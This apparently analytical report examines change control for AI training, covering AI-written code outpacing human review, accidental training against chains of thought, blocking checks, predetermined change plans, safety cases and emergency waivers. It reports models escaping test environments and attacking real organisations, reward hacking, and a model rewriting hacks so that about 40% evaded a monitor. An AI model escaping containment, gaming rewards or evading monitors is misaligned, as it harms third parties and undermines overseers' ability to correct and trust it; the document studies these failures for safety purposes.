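Software teams already have a form of change control. A programmer bundles edits into a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. AI has made the edits much faster to produce. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

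*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens next. It followed 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They had roughly done so by April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

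| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that a human reviewed at this company more than doubled. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because the total grew so much and a larger share of it skipped human review. Much of the extra human effort went into approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests as before without commenting.

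The share of the company's pull requests that undid earlier work stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss incidents in use and defects that nobody has noticed. A weakened monitor would be such a defect. It causes no visible malfunction and may even speed up training, so nobody has a reason to undo it.

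AI developers may have more careful reviewers than this company, or be under more pressure to hurry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. A human other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of being written by AI, and this share held steady. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects differences between these people and other contributors. Developers also keep their most sensitive training code private, so public repositories provide little evidence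 of how they review it.

Automated reviewers can fill some of the gap. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is a real gain, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed all of them, but about two-thirds would still have got through. A reviewer looking for bugs may also not recognise that a change weakens a safety requirement.

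A developer could reserve human attention for the files that its safety requirements depend on. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review and to keep track of the code that humans no longer read. Drawing up the list is hard. Before the upgrade, few people at Anthropic would have listed an obscure debugging flag among the settings that could bring down tens of thousands of jobs.

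### The test incidents of 2026

The 2026 security-test incidents show how much the system staff are running can differ from what a written requirement describes. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during tests because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Neither company had amended a requirement to keep its models contained, so a reviewer comparing versions of their safety frameworks would have found no weakening.

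Anthropic blames the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. Its assessment found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. The same faulty setting would have done less harm with a more cautious model. The risk from a configuration error therefore changes whenever the model does, even if the configuration stays the same.

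OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring to more of them. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained smaller models and looked for further evidence that they behaved as intended. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

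The pauses weaken the claim that a leading developer can never stop. They are weaker evidence that change control works, because OpenAI chose when to pause, what to exempt and when it had enough evidence to resume. They also came after the breach. Checking the test environment against its approved configuration might have made the pauses unnecessary, if that configuration was sound.

### Training rules broken by accident

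Developers have also accidentally broken their own training rules. The clearest cases concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Staff and automated monitors read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the code that scores the model can also read it, training may reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic therefore aims not to train its models against their chains of thought.

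In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected environments for office work, using a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic is unsure how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the steps down.

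The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published a risk report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and disclosed the error in April, so outsiders learned of it no sooner than about two months after that model's release. Anthropic may have found the error earlier, but only after training three models with it.

Anthropic had made this kind of error before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists a separate fault that affected less than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. It also lists the earlier case of Opus 4, when Anthropic seems not to have settled whether avoiding training against the chain of thought was a priority. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, doubts that these lapses are typical of Anthropic's safety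 work, because the company did not rely much on the chain of thought to argue that its models were safe.

Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI had it too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training, ran it on past runs and found that some of its scoring models had seen chains of thought. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer had judged 1.5% of attempts. Redwood, though well informed, had been unable to tell from outside that OpenAI was breaking its own rule, and OpenAI found out only by checking past runs.

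OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Showing the scorer the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, but described a kind of harm that neither measure would detect. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the scorer marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at around 3%.

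Catching the larger of Anthropic's errors need not have been expensive. Redwood suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring code receives. If 8% of them are faulty and each is an independent draw, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%

The same check would have at most a 1% chance of catching the fault that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the reader would need about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance. A person reading samples also has to know what to look for. Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours, and that a couple of weeks of one person's time would have been enough to build a process for catching faulty environments before training. It calls its reconstruction speculative, and nobody outside Anthropic can check these estimates.

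Nobody had decided to change a rule in any of these cases, so an approving body would have received no request. The change-control steps that could have caught the errors are setting a baseline and verifying the running system against it.

### Automatic checks that block a run

A developer can program its training system to start or continue only if certain tests pass. For the invented monitor, the system could check every morning that the settings match the approved version and that a planted harmful episode still sets off an alert. Redwood suggests a similar test for the chain of thought, in which the developer alters only the model's written reasoning and checks whether the score changes. A computer can run this test on far more than 100 examples.

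OpenAI now halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This rightly makes stopping the default if staff do nothing. But the process can keep running for up to half an hour, and software can copy files or contact other systems in seconds. A developer could close this gap for the most dangerous alerts by halting the process first and investigating afterwards.

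Slower checks can block a run or a wider release in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting models act more widely inside the company. The delay is modest, but a day is also a short time for a review. The Mythos Preview behaviour that most concerned Anthropic in early internal use emerged from complex work by staff, and the company's standard tests had not revealed it.

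Blocking checks use computing power and engineering time, and they interrupt work. If a developer runs 1,000 jobs a day and a check wrongly stops 1% of them, staff must clear ten false alarms every day. They will be tempted to make the check less sensitive. The developer should treat that as a weakening and send it through change control, because otherwise the same kind of small changes the check was meant to catch would gradually make it ineffective.

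A check also misses whatever its designers did not think of. Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of the examples often enough to count as a severe problem. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught, giving it up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the hacks then fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

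One of the misses in the first test is especially relevant to change control. Anthropic sometimes tells a model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to misbehave more generally. The monitor failed to flag one hack because such an instruction had described it as allowed. The instruction and the monitor were both sensible protections, and someone reviewing either one alone could easily have missed that the first would stop the second from working.

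### Changes approved in advance

Medical devices that use AI raise a similar problem, because manufacturers want to keep improving the software after a regulator has approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes a range of later changes. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thinks the plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

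A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The invented developer could write one for its monitor:

1. **Planned changes.** The team may replace the monitor with a newer model and may move the alert score within a stated range.
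2. **Method.** Before each change, an inspector tests the new version on planted harmful episodes that the team has never seen. The new version goes into use only if it catches at least 90% of them.
3. **Impact.** At 90%, the chance of catching at least one of three harmful episodes stays at 99.9%, above the 99% target.

Monitoring only one episode in five, redefining an episode, or letting the team choose the test episodes would fall outside this plan and need a full change request. Under the FDA's system, a manufacturer must likewise consider whether a change outside its plan requires a new submission, and it cannot use a plan to give the device a new purpose.

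The main burden comes at the start, when the developer has to work out which changes it will want and the approving body has to examine a whole range of them before anyone has built the new versions. The team can then replace its monitor on the day a better one is ready. This answers one of the better arguments against strict change control, which is that it keeps obsolete safeguards in place.

A plan that allows any change that "maintains effective monitoring" is too broad, because the approving body has in effect given up its power to refuse. A plan that compares each new monitor only with the last one can allow the gradual drift described earlier, which is why the example uses a fixed 90%. Plans also work only for changes that the developer can test beforehand. A device manufacturer can normally validate new software before any patient relies on it, but an AI developer that changes its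 training environments may have to train the model to find out what the change does, and by then the potentially dangerous model already exists.

The FDA also decides whether to accept the manufacturer's plan. An AI developer that wrote and approved its own plan could make changes efficiently but with no independent check, so the body that approves individual weakenings of safety requirements should also decide whether to approve the plan.

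### Safety cases that change with the system

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular system in a given context, so strictly speaking the argument no longer applies when either changes. For a training programme, the argument also has to begin before deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it defines development to include training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards.

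To keep a safety case current, the developer has to link each claim to its evidence and to the parts of the system that the evidence describes. In the invented example, the claim "we would probably catch a harmful action" depends on the monitor's 90% detection rate, which was measured with a particular monitor, alert score and log format. If someone changes the log format, the tracking system should mark both the detection rate and the main claim as unproven. Staff then either rerun the test or stop relying on the claim. This catches some combinations of changes that separate reviews would miss, because two teams' edits can affect the same claim.

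Evidence can also lose value even when no single change is responsible. Anthropic cited past experience in arguing that Mythos Preview's training was safe: similar training had not made earlier models coherently misaligned (consistently pursuing harmful goals of their own). But it gave this argument less weight than in previous reports. A good safety case would state in advance when such evidence expires, for instance after a large rise in capability.

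Keeping a detailed safety case up to date mostly takes scarce expert time, and for a system that changes daily it could occupy a permanent team. Developers can automate the links between claims, tests and settings, but this automation will not detect a danger that the argument left out. Staff may also come to treat a display full of passed tests as proof of safety, although it shows only that the system passed the tests in the argument.

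In August 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and delayed its largest run pending more evidence. A safety case is a more demanding requirement, because the developer must also explain how the evidence supports its conclusion, so that others can challenge the reasoning. It is unclear whether OpenAI has made a full safety case a formal condition for continuing frontier training. If it does, the rule's value will depend on who can reject the case and whether a change during a run means the case must be reviewed again.

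### Emergency changes that expire

Sometimes staff cannot wait for approval. Suppose the invented developer discovers at 2 a.m. that an intruder is using the monitoring system's own account to reach the model's weights. Staff would have to disconnect the monitor at once, even though this would break the requirement to review every episode.

Emergencies of this kind should be rare in training. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, but a developer can usually pause a training run without endangering anyone. In the example, staff should disconnect the monitor and also pause the run. Losing expensive computing time does not justify training without the monitor. The decision is harder if the company's security team is using the model to fight the intruder, because stopping the model could also do harm.

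An emergency rule could let one duty manager approve a departure from a safety requirement for 24 hours, provided that staff save every log and a copy of the model's weights from before the change. The approving body would review the decision within those 24 hours. When they ended, the training system would automatically restore the old requirement, or stop the run if it could not. The same manager could not approve a second 24 hours.

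If the developer kept training during those 24 hours, restoring the setting does not remove what the model learned from unmonitored episodes. The approving body must also decide whether the developer may keep the resulting weights. It could have the monitor run on the saved logs before deciding, or require the developer to return to the saved copy. In a 60-day run, going back would lose less than 2% of the training. That loss is tolerable in a genuine emergency, and it discourages a team from declaring a false one.

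The rule does not stop a team from having one emergency after another, each with a new manager's approval. The developer should count emergency changes and waivers together, so that the limit on renewing a waiver covers both. It should also put the expiry timer in the baseline, because a timer is a setting that someone can edit.
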